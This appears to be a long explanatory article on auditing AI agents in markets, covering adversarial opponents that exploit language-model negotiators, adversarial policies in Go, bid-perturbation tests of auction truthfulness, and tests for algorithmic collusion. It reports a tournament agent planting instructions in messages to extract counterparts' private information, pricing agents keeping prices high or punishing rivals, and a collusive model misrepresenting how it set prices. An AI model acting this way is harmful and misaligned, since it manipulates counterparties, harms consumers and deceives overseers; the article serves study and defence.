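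The two studies' results also differ on familiar tactics. Huang, Payne and colleagues found that models resisted extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, and they suggest that strange tactics succeed because safety training doesn't cover them. But many of the messages that Wang and colleagues' search selected used these same two familiar tactics. The studies used different models and games, which may explain the difference, or the search may have found more effective wording.

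In a negotiation tournament that MIT Sloan describes, one of the agents most successful at claiming value put instructions in its messages to try to make its counterparts reveal private information. According to the article, people would probably have recognised the request as inappropriate.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests how well newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, arrange meetings and buy products for a user. Its main score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the available value that the agent secures. When buying products, all four models scored close to zero, even against sellers that had not been told to manipulate them. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.12 in buying and 0.21 in scheduling. The same instructions hardly changed GPT-4.1's score.

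Hostile counterparties substantially lowered the scheduling scores of three of the four models. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the only model that often refused hostile scheduling requests. In buying, the scores of agents that did not refuse barely changed, but they were already close to zero, the lowest possible score. Because of this floor, a deal that is worse than refusing scores the same as one that just breaks even. An auditor who wants to detect the kind of loss that GPT-OSS-120B made needs a measure that can go negative.

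Opening offers may partly explain the low buying scores. The seller in this benchmark always makes the first offer, at a price above the buyer's maximum. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use it to get a better deal. The models' final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. An opponent selected for profit would therefore tend to open with an extreme demand, even if nobody had told it to.

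### Rules distilled from the worst games

The search gives the auditor records of the games in which the target did worst. Wang and colleagues used these records to repair the targets without changing the models' weights. They selected the games in which the target ended below zero, or in which the opponent won an auction with a surplus of at least 25. They then asked the target model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, which they put at the start of its prompt.

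In ultimatum bargaining, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's average surplus from −25 to 7. Every target's average rose above zero, as the last column of the table shows. In the auctions, the opponent no longer won with a surplus of 25 or more.

A surplus of 7 is far less than the 20 from an even split. Qwen3-32B appears to have earned exactly 5 in every game after the repair, taking 35 of the 100 units each time. Its rules stopped it from accepting less than its costs but didn't make it a good negotiator. The comparison includes only games against the hostile opponent, so it doesn't show whether the rules make a target refuse good offers from honest opponents.

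More importantly, these tests used the same opponent whose attacks the rules were based on. A real opponent could run the search again against the repaired agent. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most repaired agents withstand a newly optimised opponent and that a minority need further rounds of repair, but they give no figures.

### Lessons from Go

Research on the board game Go gives some reason for caution. The open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent, or *adversarial policy*, against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, but it loses to human amateurs. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as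 safe until the opponent captures it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training, and the retrained program never lost to the original opponent. Further training raised the opponent's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either, as the new program lost 78% of its games against a retrained opponent.

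The remaining defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining the program against it. The final program could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but Tseng and colleagues then used less than 5% of the program's computing power to train a new opponent that won 81% of games. The defence had some effect, because this opponent won only 4% of games when the program searched eight times as much before each move. However, the attacker from the last round still won 42% of games against a program that searched far more than that. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring, which humans can easily learn to avoid.

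Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defence. Resisting the opponent that exposed it is therefore the easier test for a repaired agent, and an auditor should run a new search against the agent before calling it safe.

Go may overstate the difficulty, since further training can make agents harder to exploit in other games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the same kind of test to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against an early version of Solly earned about 1 unit per round, while those trained against later versions earned about 0.25. An opponent that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. The lower figure may partly reflect opponents that failed to learn the best attack.

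### Repairs that face new opponents

Several projects build changing opponents into an agent's training. *RL-ADA* (2026) pits a business dialogue agent against an adversary in matches of 180 conversations. After each match, the weaker side trains against a frozen copy of the other. About 70% of its training examples come from failures, and the rest come from successes so that it doesn't forget what already worked. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) instead trains an agent against a pool of exploitative opponents. The paper warns that the pool may not represent human adversaries well enough, and recommends testing against people before any use in real markets.

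*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves that no single strategy in its negotiation games is best against every opponent. For example, an agent that ignores all deadlines avoids being rushed by false ones but loses deals when a deadline is real. Agents that adapt to each opponent could avoid this trade-off, but giving a model its record of past games isn't enough. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times in a row with access to that record, their results mostly stagnated.

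Bargaining offers a protection that Go lacks, because the agent can refuse a deal. In ultimatum bargaining, a few lines of code outside the model could subtract the agent's cost from its proposed share and reject the deal if the result is negative. No message from the opponent could override that check, so the agent's surplus could never fall below zero. The opponent could still take almost all of the 40 units, and the check would not help in the auction, where the agent's mistake is to bid too little. The check also needs a reliable figure for what the deal is worth, which a buyer of untested work may not have.

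## Testing a running system from outside

Most people who trade on a platform can't read its code. They see only their own bids, which ones won and what they paid, but that can be enough to raise suspicion. NextRoll (2018), a company that buys advertising space, found that it often paid about 90% of its bid on an exchange that supposedly ran second-price auctions. In a real second-price auction, there is no obvious reason for the price to be the same fraction of the winner's bid so often.

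A suspicious pattern in old receipts can have an innocent explanation, such as one rival who always bids slightly less. A participant learns more by deliberately changing its bids and measuring how its surplus changes.

### Scaling bids up and down

Websites often auction an advertising slot each time someone loads a page, so an advertiser can run an experiment across thousands of auctions. In a *bid-perturbation test*, the advertiser multiplies its bids by 1 + α in one random group of auctions and by 1 − α in another, then compares the average surplus of the two groups. If the average surplus is higher in the group with lower bids, the advertiser gains by shading its bids, or bidding less than its true value.

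*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) turns this comparison into an index. Let U(β) be the average surplus from bidding β times the true value, and W the average value won per auction with honest bids. For small α,

index = 1 + [U(1 + α) − U(1 − α)] / (2αW)

The published definition scales the advertiser's values instead of its bids, but the two definitions converge as α shrinks. The index is 1 for a truthful auction and 0 for a first-price auction (Deng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2021, *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*). An advertiser gains by shading its bids when the index is below 1 and by overbidding when it is above 1. Shading by a small fraction s raises its surplus by about s(1 − index)W.

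In an invented example, an agent values a slot at 10 credits, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. The agent tries bids of 9 and 11, so α is 0.1. Honest bids would win half the time, so W is 5 and 2αW is 1.

| What the winner pays | Average surplus at 9 | Average surplus at 11 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rival bid | 2.475 | 2.475 | 1 |
| Highest rival bid or half its own bid, whichever is more | 1.97 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
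| Its own bid | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0 |

The rule in the middle row is realistic. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) mentions publishers who set a minimum price such as half the highest bid. Under that rule, an honest bid earns 1.875 credits on average, and a bid of 9 earns about 0.09 more. The index predicts a gain of 0.125 for a bid of 9, which is too high because the index measures only the slope at the honest bid. The best bid is 8, which earns 0.125 more than the honest bid.

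Unlike the numerical methods that auditors use when they have the code, the index doesn't require a search for the best misreport. But it averages over all of an agent's bids and measures only the effect of scaling them together. If an agent gains by raising its low bids and lowering its high ones, the two effects can cancel and leave an index near 1. The tester also has to know how much it values a slot, and an error in that value causes an error in the calculated surplus.

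### How many auctions the test needs

In the middle row, average surplus differs by 0.25 credits, while the surplus from a single auction ranges from −1 to 5.5. The standard deviation is about 2.4 credits at a bid of 9 and 2.0 at a bid of 11. The agent needs about 1,230 auctions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

With changes of 1% instead of 10%, the difference falls to 0.025 credits and the test needs about 120,000 auctions per group. The required sample size grows with 1/α², so larger changes need fewer auctions. But larger changes give less information about the slope at the honest bid, and they can be expensive. In the example, the raised bids cost the agent about 190 credits over the whole test compared with honest bidding, and the lowered bids recover about 115 of those.

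Feng and colleagues instead look for the single bid that earns the most on average, to estimate the agent's regret from bidding honestly. Their method randomly divides each day's auctions into blocks. The agent bids honestly in one block and tries a different bid in each of the others. It chooses these bids by their average surplus so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Poor bids soon drop out, so the agent uses most auctions to test promising ones.

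Their guarantee is demanding. If the surplus lies between −U and U, the agent must try a bid in about

32U² ln t / Δ²

auctions by day t to rule it out reliably, where Δ is how far that bid falls short of the best one. With U = 10 credits, Δ = 0.1 and t = 100, that is about 1.5 million auctions. This is a worst-case limit, and in simulated auctions the method did better than choosing bids at random. An agent that buys a few dozen services a week still couldn't run either test on its own, so several buyers would have to pool their results.

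### When today's bids set tomorrow's prices

Feng and colleagues assume that every auction comes from the same distribution, whatever the agent bid before. This assumption fails if the seller uses past bids to set its *reserve price*, the lowest price it will accept. Each auction can then be truthful on its own, with an index of 1, even though bidding honestly every time leads the seller to charge the agent more in later auctions.

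To test whether a seller uses past bids to set later reserve prices, a buyer must change its bids in one period and measure its surplus in the next. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) shows that several natural designs fail, including adding a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose a lone buyer bids 2 credits half the time and 5 the other half. A reserve of 5 brings the seller 2.5 credits per auction on average and a reserve of 2 brings in 2, so the seller picks 5. If the buyer adds 2 to every bid, its bids become 4 and 7. A reserve of 7 brings in 3.5 and a reserve of 4 brings in 4, so the seller lowers the reserve from 5 to 4. The buyer would wrongly conclude that higher bids lead to lower reserves. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this error because the seller's best reserve rises by that factor too.

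Assigning individual bids at random can also ruin the test. Sellers compute reserves separately for different parts of their traffic, such as each website. If the buyer raises half its bids on a website and lowers the other half, the seller learns from all of them together, and both groups face the same reserve the next day. The buyer therefore has to raise all its bids on one website and lower all its bids on another, so it must guess how the seller divides its traffic. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, add that other business rules may constrain the reserve and make the effect harder to detect.

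Both papers validated their tests on real auction data. Buyers could measure the effect of their past bids even when they saw only the price they paid and not the reserve. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) goes further by running two experiments on the same traffic. One tests whether honest bidding is best within each auction, and the other whether the surplus from honest bidding depends on earlier bids. The second can also reveal a delay between a bid and its effect on the reserve. On data from a major exchange, the tests identified first-price and second-price auctions that used reserves learned from past bids.

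An auditor with the seller's accounts may not need an experiment at all. Deng and colleagues study a seller that learns a reserve for a buyer in one stage and applies it in the next. If the reserve always scales in proportion to the buyer's bids, then

index = 1 − R/W

where R is the average revenue the seller earns from that buyer because of the reserve, when the reserve is above every rival bid. If R is a fifth of W, the index is 0.8, and shading by 10% gains the buyer about 2% of W. Among reserves of this kind, one that raises more money from the reserve always creates a stronger incentive to shade. More complicated rules can do better. Deng and colleagues found some that offered a better trade-off on both synthetic and real bids.

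The more bidders share a reserve price, the less any one of them can move it. *Robust Clearing Price Mechanisms for Reserve Price Optimization* (Feng and Lahaie, 2021) analyses a mechanism in which one of n similar bidders who shades its bid by 10% lowers the common reserve by about 10%/n, or 1% with ten bidders. An operator who controls five of the ten accounts could lower it by about 5%, so an auditor who perturbs the bids of only one account will underestimate what such an operator can gain.

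### How the test disturbs what it measures

The two groups in an experiment can affect each other. If a tester enters bids of 11 and 9 from two accounts in the same second-price auction, the lower bid may set the price for the higher one. Separate auctions prevent this, but the groups may still share a budget, so the raised bids can use up money that would have funded the lowered bids later in the day.

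A platform has the same problem when it tests a change on some participants. Suppose it gives half the buying agents a tool that raises their bids. They win more slots, mostly at the expense of the other half, so the tool looks useful. If everyone gets it, each agent may win as often as before but pay more. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) found that such interference unpredictably biased simple experiments on second-price markets, whether the platform split the advertisers or the people who saw the ads.

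Rivals also take time to adapt when the rules change. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) studied revenue data from an exchange run by Xandr, where auctions switched from second-price to first-price. In some cases, the pattern suggested that bidders didn't lower their bids enough at first and later corrected this, though its strength depended on the statistical model. A test in the first weeks after a change therefore measures which bids are profitable against rivals who haven't adjusted. A longer test includes their adjustment but is more likely to overlap with another rule change.

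A platform that recognises the auditor can defeat the test. An account whose bids are always exactly 10% above or below a round number is easy to spot, and a seller that sets a separate reserve price for each buyer could give that account a fair price. An auditor would do better to run the test through established buyers and vary the scaling factors. Even then, a fair result applies only to the accounts tested.

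### Tests with control of every bid

Platforms can avoid most of these problems by replaying old auctions on a copy of the system. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) tests a system in which a learned model shortlists ads for the auction. It replays 1,000 logged auctions, scaling one advertiser's bid by ten factors from 0.2 to 2 and keeping everything else the same. To pass, an ad that makes the shortlist at one bid must also make it at every higher bid tested. Failures were rare enough that the paper reports them in units of one in 100,000. The test covers only which ads are shortlisted, so a system could pass it and still charge prices that reward shading. Replays also hold rivals' bids fixed, so they can't show how rivals would respond.

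In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) examine how many such tests an auditor needs if it can submit any combination of bids but can't see the code. A truthful mechanism never gives a participant less for bidding more. A violation may occur at only one combination of bids, so finding it can take on the order of 2ⁿ queries with n participants, or about a billion for 30 participants who can each bid only high or low.

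Milionis and Pires settle for distinguishing a truthful mechanism from one that is far from truthful, meaning that its results would have to change on at least a fraction ε of bid combinations to make it truthful. Their tester picks a random participant, fixes the others' bids at random and compares two of the participant's possible bids. It rejects the mechanism if the higher bid receives less. The number of queries grows roughly as n/ε times a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of participants. With 30 participants and ε = 1%, n/ε is 3,000. They also prove that no tester can use far fewer queries, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. A second version also checks prices and needs a similar number of queries, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of possible bids.

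The tester never rejects a truthful mechanism, so a rejection proves that the mechanism is untruthful. A pass gives little information about how much an agent could gain by misreporting. A mechanism might be untruthful on only 0.1% of bid combinations and still let an agent gain a large amount on those, while another might be untruthful on almost all combinations but let nobody gain more than a fraction of a credit. Milionis and Pires acknowledge that their measure of distance doesn't translate into the gain from misreporting. They also assume that the auditor can set everyone's bids, so the tester is better suited to a regulator with access to a test copy than to an ordinary buyer.

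### Auditing a pricing algorithm from its log

All these tests examine the platform's rules. To check whether sellers' algorithms are colluding, an auditor has to examine the sellers' decisions. The auditor can do this from the sellers' logs without reading the algorithms, as Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed for regulating algorithmic collusion. The auditor looks for periods in which a seller would have earned more by charging a lower price. A competing seller would have undercut its rivals in those periods, so a log with many of them suggests collusion.

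Suppose two sellers offer the same service, which costs each 4 credits to provide. Prices are whole numbers, and 100 buyers go to the cheaper seller or split evenly in a tie. If both charge 10, each earns 300 credits per period, but either could have charged 9 and earned 500. The regret is 200 per period, and the log fails. If both charge 6, each earns 100, and undercutting to 5 would also earn 100, so the log passes. Regret is calculated with the rival's price held fixed, so a seller can't justify its price by saying that a lower one would have started a price war.

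For every price in the log, the auditor should test whether the seller would have earned more by replacing it with another, because comparing the log only with the best single price can miss collusion. Suppose both sellers charge 6 in two thirds of the periods and 10 in the rest, always in step. Each earns about 167 credits on average. The best single price would have been 9, which sells only when the rival charges 10 and also earns about 167. The overall regret is zero even though the sellers collude a third of the time. If the auditor looks only at the periods in which the seller charged 10, the regret is 200 in each. If the algorithm also received demand forecasts or other information, the auditor should separate the periods by that information too.

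The difficult part is estimating what the other prices would have earned. If the seller occasionally picks a price at random and records the probability of each choice, the auditor can use those periods as an experiment. A seller that charges 9 in a random 1% of periods has about 100 observations of that price after 10,000 periods. If profit at that price has a standard deviation of 250 credits, the standard error is 25, which is small enough to detect a regret of 200 but barely small enough to detect one of 50. If the seller never tried 9, a strict auditor could assume the highest profit consistent with the log, which here means assuming that all 100 buyers would have come. This gives sellers a reason to experiment, but an honest seller that never experimented can fail the audit.

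A pass means that the seller priced well given what its rivals did, but its prices can still be very high. A seller without close competitors passes when it charges the monopoly price. Two sellers who agree to divide the customers between them also pass at that price, because neither faces competition for its own customers. A seller can also pass by exaggerating its costs. If the sellers who charge 10 credits claim that the service costs them 8, each appears to earn 100 per period and appears to gain nothing by undercutting to 9, which would also earn 100. To catch this, the auditor needs invoices, or at least a plausible range of costs.

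A failure doesn't prove collusion either, since a badly designed algorithm may never have learned that undercutting is profitable. Distinguishing collusion from bad design requires experiments on the agents themselves.

### What competition authorities can do

*AI and collusion*, a March 2026 post by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes four ways algorithms can support collusion. Firms may agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. They may exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm. They may each use an algorithm that follows price increases and predictably punishes undercutting. Advanced AI systems told to maximise profit may also learn to coordinate without anyone intending it.

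The first is clearly illegal, and the second can be. The other two are harder to prosecute, because UK law on collusion generally requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". These are also the cases in which a regret test would help most. The CMA notes that it may be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation, in which it doesn't have to prove that the firms had any understanding, so evidence that a seller repeatedly passed up profitable price cuts could matter there.

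The CMA also reports that it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion and has the expertise to investigate pricing systems, including their outcomes and how users interact with them. It can investigate covertly as well as openly. Firms that break the law risk fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, and individuals can face disqualification as directors or criminal conviction. The CMA offers informants up to £250,000, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, propose in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that regulators simulate language-model sellers to learn which conditions lead to collusion.

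The CMA's advice to firms is less demanding. It says they may in some cases need to audit the data and statistical methods behind their prices. If a language model sets prices, the CMA suggests testing how it responds to differently worded prompts and explicitly instructing it not to collude. It presents these as steps to consider and names no statistical test that would clear a firm. So although passing a regret test is useful evidence, it gives a firm no legal protection.

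### Records an agent marketplace would need

The tests above require more than a list of completed sales. To repeat a bid-perturbation test, an auditor needs the winning and losing bids, the price charged, and the reserve and version of the rules used in that auction. If the platform learns reserves from past bids, it must also record which bids it used and how it divided the traffic. Without these records, the auditor has to guess how the platform set its reserves and prices, as an outside buyer does.

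For regret tests, each seller would have to record the prices it considered, the probability of each, the information its algorithm had at the time, its sales and its costs. This is awkward for sellers that are language models, which usually output one price and no probabilities. If the operator saves the full prompt and the exact model version, an auditor can rerun the decision a thousand times and count how often each price comes up, but only until the provider retires that version. The marketplace could instead add a small random change to each price and record the change.

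Messages between agents also matter, including those sent through a shared pricing service, because any exchange of sensitive information would appear there. It also matters which operator controls each account. An operator that runs two competing accounts has no reason to undercut itself, and a regret test on either account would wrongly indicate collusion between rivals.

A platform could falsify its own log, so the auditor should compare a sample of entries with the receipts that buyers and sellers hold. If sellers could see a complete, current record of each other's prices and costs, they could coordinate more easily and notice undercutting immediately, so the marketplace should give this record to the auditor but not to sellers. Marketplaces on public blockchains can't hide anything they record openly from sellers.

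## Telling collusion from high prices

A seller that keeps passing up profitable price cuts may be colluding or just bad at pricing. To find out which, researchers simulate a market, make one agent cut its price and watch how the others react.

### The two-seller game

Most of this work uses the same game as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. Two sellers offer similar products that cost them 1 per unit to supply. They set prices at the same time, see the results and play again. The cheaper seller gets more of the customers but not all of them, and some customers buy nothing. Out of 100 potential customers, a seller that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ serves

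100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each seller charges 1.473 and earns 22.3. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925 and earn 33.7 on each product. The *price index* places any price p between these two:

index = (p − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The competitive price has an index of 0 and the monopoly price an index of 1.

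If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can cut to about 1.66 and earn 41.2, which leaves the other with 20. Suppose the other seller answers by charging the competitive price forever. The cheater gains 7.5 once and then loses 11.4 in every later period, so cheating doesn't pay if its discount factor δ satisfies

δ ≥ (41.2 − 33.7) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.40

Two reasonably patient sellers can therefore keep the monopoly price without ever communicating, provided each expects the other to retaliate.

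### From Q-learners to language models

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs play this game. Each program received both prices from the previous period and began by trying prices at random. The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price, and they responded to price cuts with cuts of their own that faded over several periods.

Many economists doubted that this would happen in real markets. Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods or more to reach such prices, and no firm would let a program set random prices for that long. A language model doesn't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 play the same game. In each period, an agent received its cost, its own recent sales and profits, both sellers' recent prices, and its notes from the previous period. The prompts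 left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 games of 300 periods with each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority without mentioning collusion or retaliation. One added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

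Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The other prompt's remark about lower prices can't have given its agents any new information, since agents with the profitability prompt also knew it when asked. A merchant could innocently write either prompt, and a regulator reading them would have trouble guessing which leads to higher prices.

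Fish and colleagues report similar results with unequal products, noisy demand, mixed agents and the newer GPT-5.2. They define algorithmic collusion broadly, to include any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to.

### Why a high price proves little

If two sellers use software that always charges twice the cost, both post 2.00, an index of 1.17, and each earns about one and a half times the competitive profit. Either could raise its profit from 33.3 to 42.1 by cutting its price by 10%, because the other wouldn't react. The price stays high only because neither program tries other prices, whereas a seller in a cartel keeps its price high because its rivals would punish a cut.

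Two sellers' prices can move together without collusion. Sellers who maximise only this period's profit also follow each other's prices, because the best response to a cheaper rival is a lower price. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on its rival's price one period earlier. With the profitability prompt, when the rival's price was lower by 1, the agent's price was lower by about 0.10. This is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, as they say, but also with sellers who consider only the current period. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) told agents based on the open model gpt-oss-20b to ignore the future, then ran the same kind of regression. The coefficient was 0.21, about twice as large, although such agents have no reason to punish a rival.

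The cause of high prices matters for the remedy. If both sellers just charge twice the cost, one can profit by installing better software, and the price may then fall without intervention. If each would punish the other for cutting its price, better software might learn to leave the price alone. Some economists would say that the distinction doesn't matter much. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that consumers suffer from high prices whatever process produced them, and that regulators can't verify the reasoning of human executives either. That is a good reason to measure prices.

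### Forcing a cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu test for punishment directly. They pause a simulated market partway through and copy it, including every agent's history and notes and the random seeds for its later answers. In one copy, they make a seller cut its price for one period. They then run both copies with the same seeds, so any difference between them should come from the price cut.

In their example, both sellers charge 1.81 and the researchers force one down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period, while its twin in the untouched copy still charges 1.81, it has matched the whole cut. Its response is

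(1.81 − 1.63) / (1.81 − 1.63) = 1 per unit

The demand formula puts the cheater's profit at 36.7 in the period of the cut, up from 32.8. If the cheater then returns its price to 1.81 just as its rival drops to 1.63, it earns 23.0. It gains 3.9 and then loses 9.8, so the cut lowers its total profit.

A seller that cared only about current profit would also lower its price after a rival's cut, so a response above zero isn't necessarily punishment. The best response to a price of 1.81 is about 1.62, and to 1.63 it is about 1.54. If a rival cut its price from 1.81 to 1.63, such a seller would lower its own by roughly 0.08, or 0.42 per unit of the cut. Tran and Yu conclude that a seller punishes only if its response is clearly above this baseline and the cheater loses money on the cut.

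A simulated market can produce odd results for many reasons, so they also run placebo tests with agents that can't collude, such as agents told to count only the current period's profit. If these agents also reach high prices, something other than the threat of punishment must be responsible.

Another check multiplies all costs and prices by ten, as if the market had switched to a smaller currency unit. Only the unit changes, so sellers at an equilibrium would also multiply their prices by ten and keep the same index, whether they were competing or colluding. One of the trained agents instead charged its cost plus 0.50 in both currencies. Its index fell from 0.06, at a cost of 1 and a price of 1.50, to −0.94, at a cost of 10 and a price of 10.50. An auditor who had tested only one currency could have mistaken this fixed markup for competitive pricing.

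Finally, Tran and Yu run the test on agents known to punish. Q-learners in the pricing game cut their price by 1.30 for each unit a rival cut, so if the rival went from 1.81 to 1.63, they would drop to about 1.58. The rival lost money by cheating. Language-model agents instructed to punish cut by 1.72 per unit in the same game.

The test failed to detect one group of known punishers. Tran and Yu also study a simulated financial market, in which informed traders can collude by placing smaller orders. They told some traders to punish whenever the total order flow looked too large. Uninformed traders add random orders to that total, so the agents often punished when nobody had cheated. These false alarms made the agents trade far more aggressively than they had agreed to. Their response to a forced deviation was 0.06 ± 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. An auditor could easily miss punishment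 in a market where the agents can't tell cheating from noise.

The test raised few false alarms. Of 140 tests on language-model traders that had not been instructed to punish, two showed a significant positive response, no more than chance would produce.

Commercial interfaces also add noise. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without any forced cut, models they hosted on their own servers gave the same answer in both copies in 94% to 98% of calls. Models they reached through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer, did so in only 23% to 45%. The noise doesn't bias the average, but an auditor needs many more repetitions to detect the same response.

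### What agents learned from their training partners

Tran and Yu also trained small language models with reinforcement learning. They varied the training opponent, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run for each opponent. The last column gives the cheater's total gain from a 10% cut over nine periods, as a multiple of one period's competitive profit.

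| Opponent in training | Price against its own copy | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Before training, the model's prices had an average index of 13, or about 7.40 for a product that cost 1. Its profit was 13% of the competitive level. An auditor who looked only at the price index would have mistaken this pricing for an extreme cartel. After training against a copy of itself, the model charged a fixed markup that put its price near the competitive level.

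The tit-for-tat opponent always charged the agent's price from the previous period, so each price cut ended up hurting the agent. The agent learned to keep its price high but not to punish, because tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the agent never had to respond to a cut. When two copies of this agent play each other, both charge 2.00 in every period, though either would gain by undercutting the other. All three training runs gave this result.

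The cheating opponent charged the monopoly price in about half the periods and 10% to 25% less in the rest. Against it, the agent learned to match the last price it had seen. When the agent plays a copy of itself, both charge 2.00 and match each other's cuts, so their prices are the same as the tit-for-tat pair's until someone cuts a price. A regression on past prices can't distinguish the two pairs either, because the prices almost never change. The regret test on sellers' logs would fail both pairs because it holds the rival's price fixed.

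Only four of nine runs against the cheater produced pairs that enforced the high price, and two of those did so narrowly. In three other runs, the copies matched the cheater's price cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the remaining two, the copies undercut each other. With so few runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

Even the four successful pairs deter only large cuts. For a seller at 2.00, a 10% cut earns an extra 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, and a matching cut by the rival costs the seller 0.434 in the next period. If the two then keep taking turns charging the lower price, the original cut loses money only if δ is above 0.395/0.434, or about 0.91. With δ = 0.95, it loses 0.18 over an endless game but gains 0.20 over the first nine periods. Cuts of 2% and 5% were generally profitable, and cuts of 20% lost money. An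 auditor should therefore test cuts of several sizes and follow them for longer than nine periods. Otherwise, the verdict may depend on an arbitrary choice of cut size or number of periods.

The agents trained against the cheater also failed to learn a better strategy. Answering a cut with a very low price stopped the cheater from cheating for ten periods, and would have earned the agent about 5% more than matching the cut. But the agents tried this price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers, too rarely for the training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu inserted the price war into one answer in ten and rewarded it like any other, the agents learned it in all four new runs, but in three of those runs they started price wars only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted them. Q-learners, which try every price, almost always found the price war without this help,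 but they needed about thirty times as much experience.

Nobody trained these agents to collude. A firm might well train its pricing agent to cope with a rival that undercuts it, and if a competitor buys the same agent, the two could end up enforcing high prices. The evidence comes from models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in a very simple market, and several of the pairs stopped keeping prices high when the currency unit changed. The test also uses only single-period price cuts, so it would miss agents that punish only persistent undercutting.

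### Prompted models and their written reasons

Most firms that let a language model set prices will prompt it rather than train it. Tran and Yu tested nine prompted set-ups in the pricing game and found convincing punishment in one, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting. It matched a 10% price cut almost exactly, responding with 1.01 units of price cut per unit, against a baseline of 0.37. But only two of its eight games reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

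This partly conflicts with Fish and colleagues, who found that their results held up with GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu used the same prompts but ended their games after 100 periods instead of 300, while prices were still falling in two of the eight games. Longer games might have changed the result in either direction.

Most of the other prompted models seemed to apply fixed rules. Six open models had price indices from 0.26 to 2.02, apparently ranging from mild competition to prices far above a monopolist's. But the index usually changed when the currency unit did, which suggests that the models were choosing numbers that looked reasonable.

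An auditor could look for collusion in the plans these agents write down. The plans somewhat influence prices. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in their games, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopolist's markup over cost. When they inserted a plan to undercut the rival, prices fell by about the same amount.

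An effect of this size leaves most of the high price unexplained, and what agents write about retaliation doesn't reliably show whether they retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses, and none retaliated. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models and found that honest reasoning doesn't indicate competitive pricing. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate but misrepresented how it set its prices. The model that most accurately described how it set its prices also charged more than the competitive price. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found that neither private notes nor public justifications reliably revealed an agent's pricing strategy.

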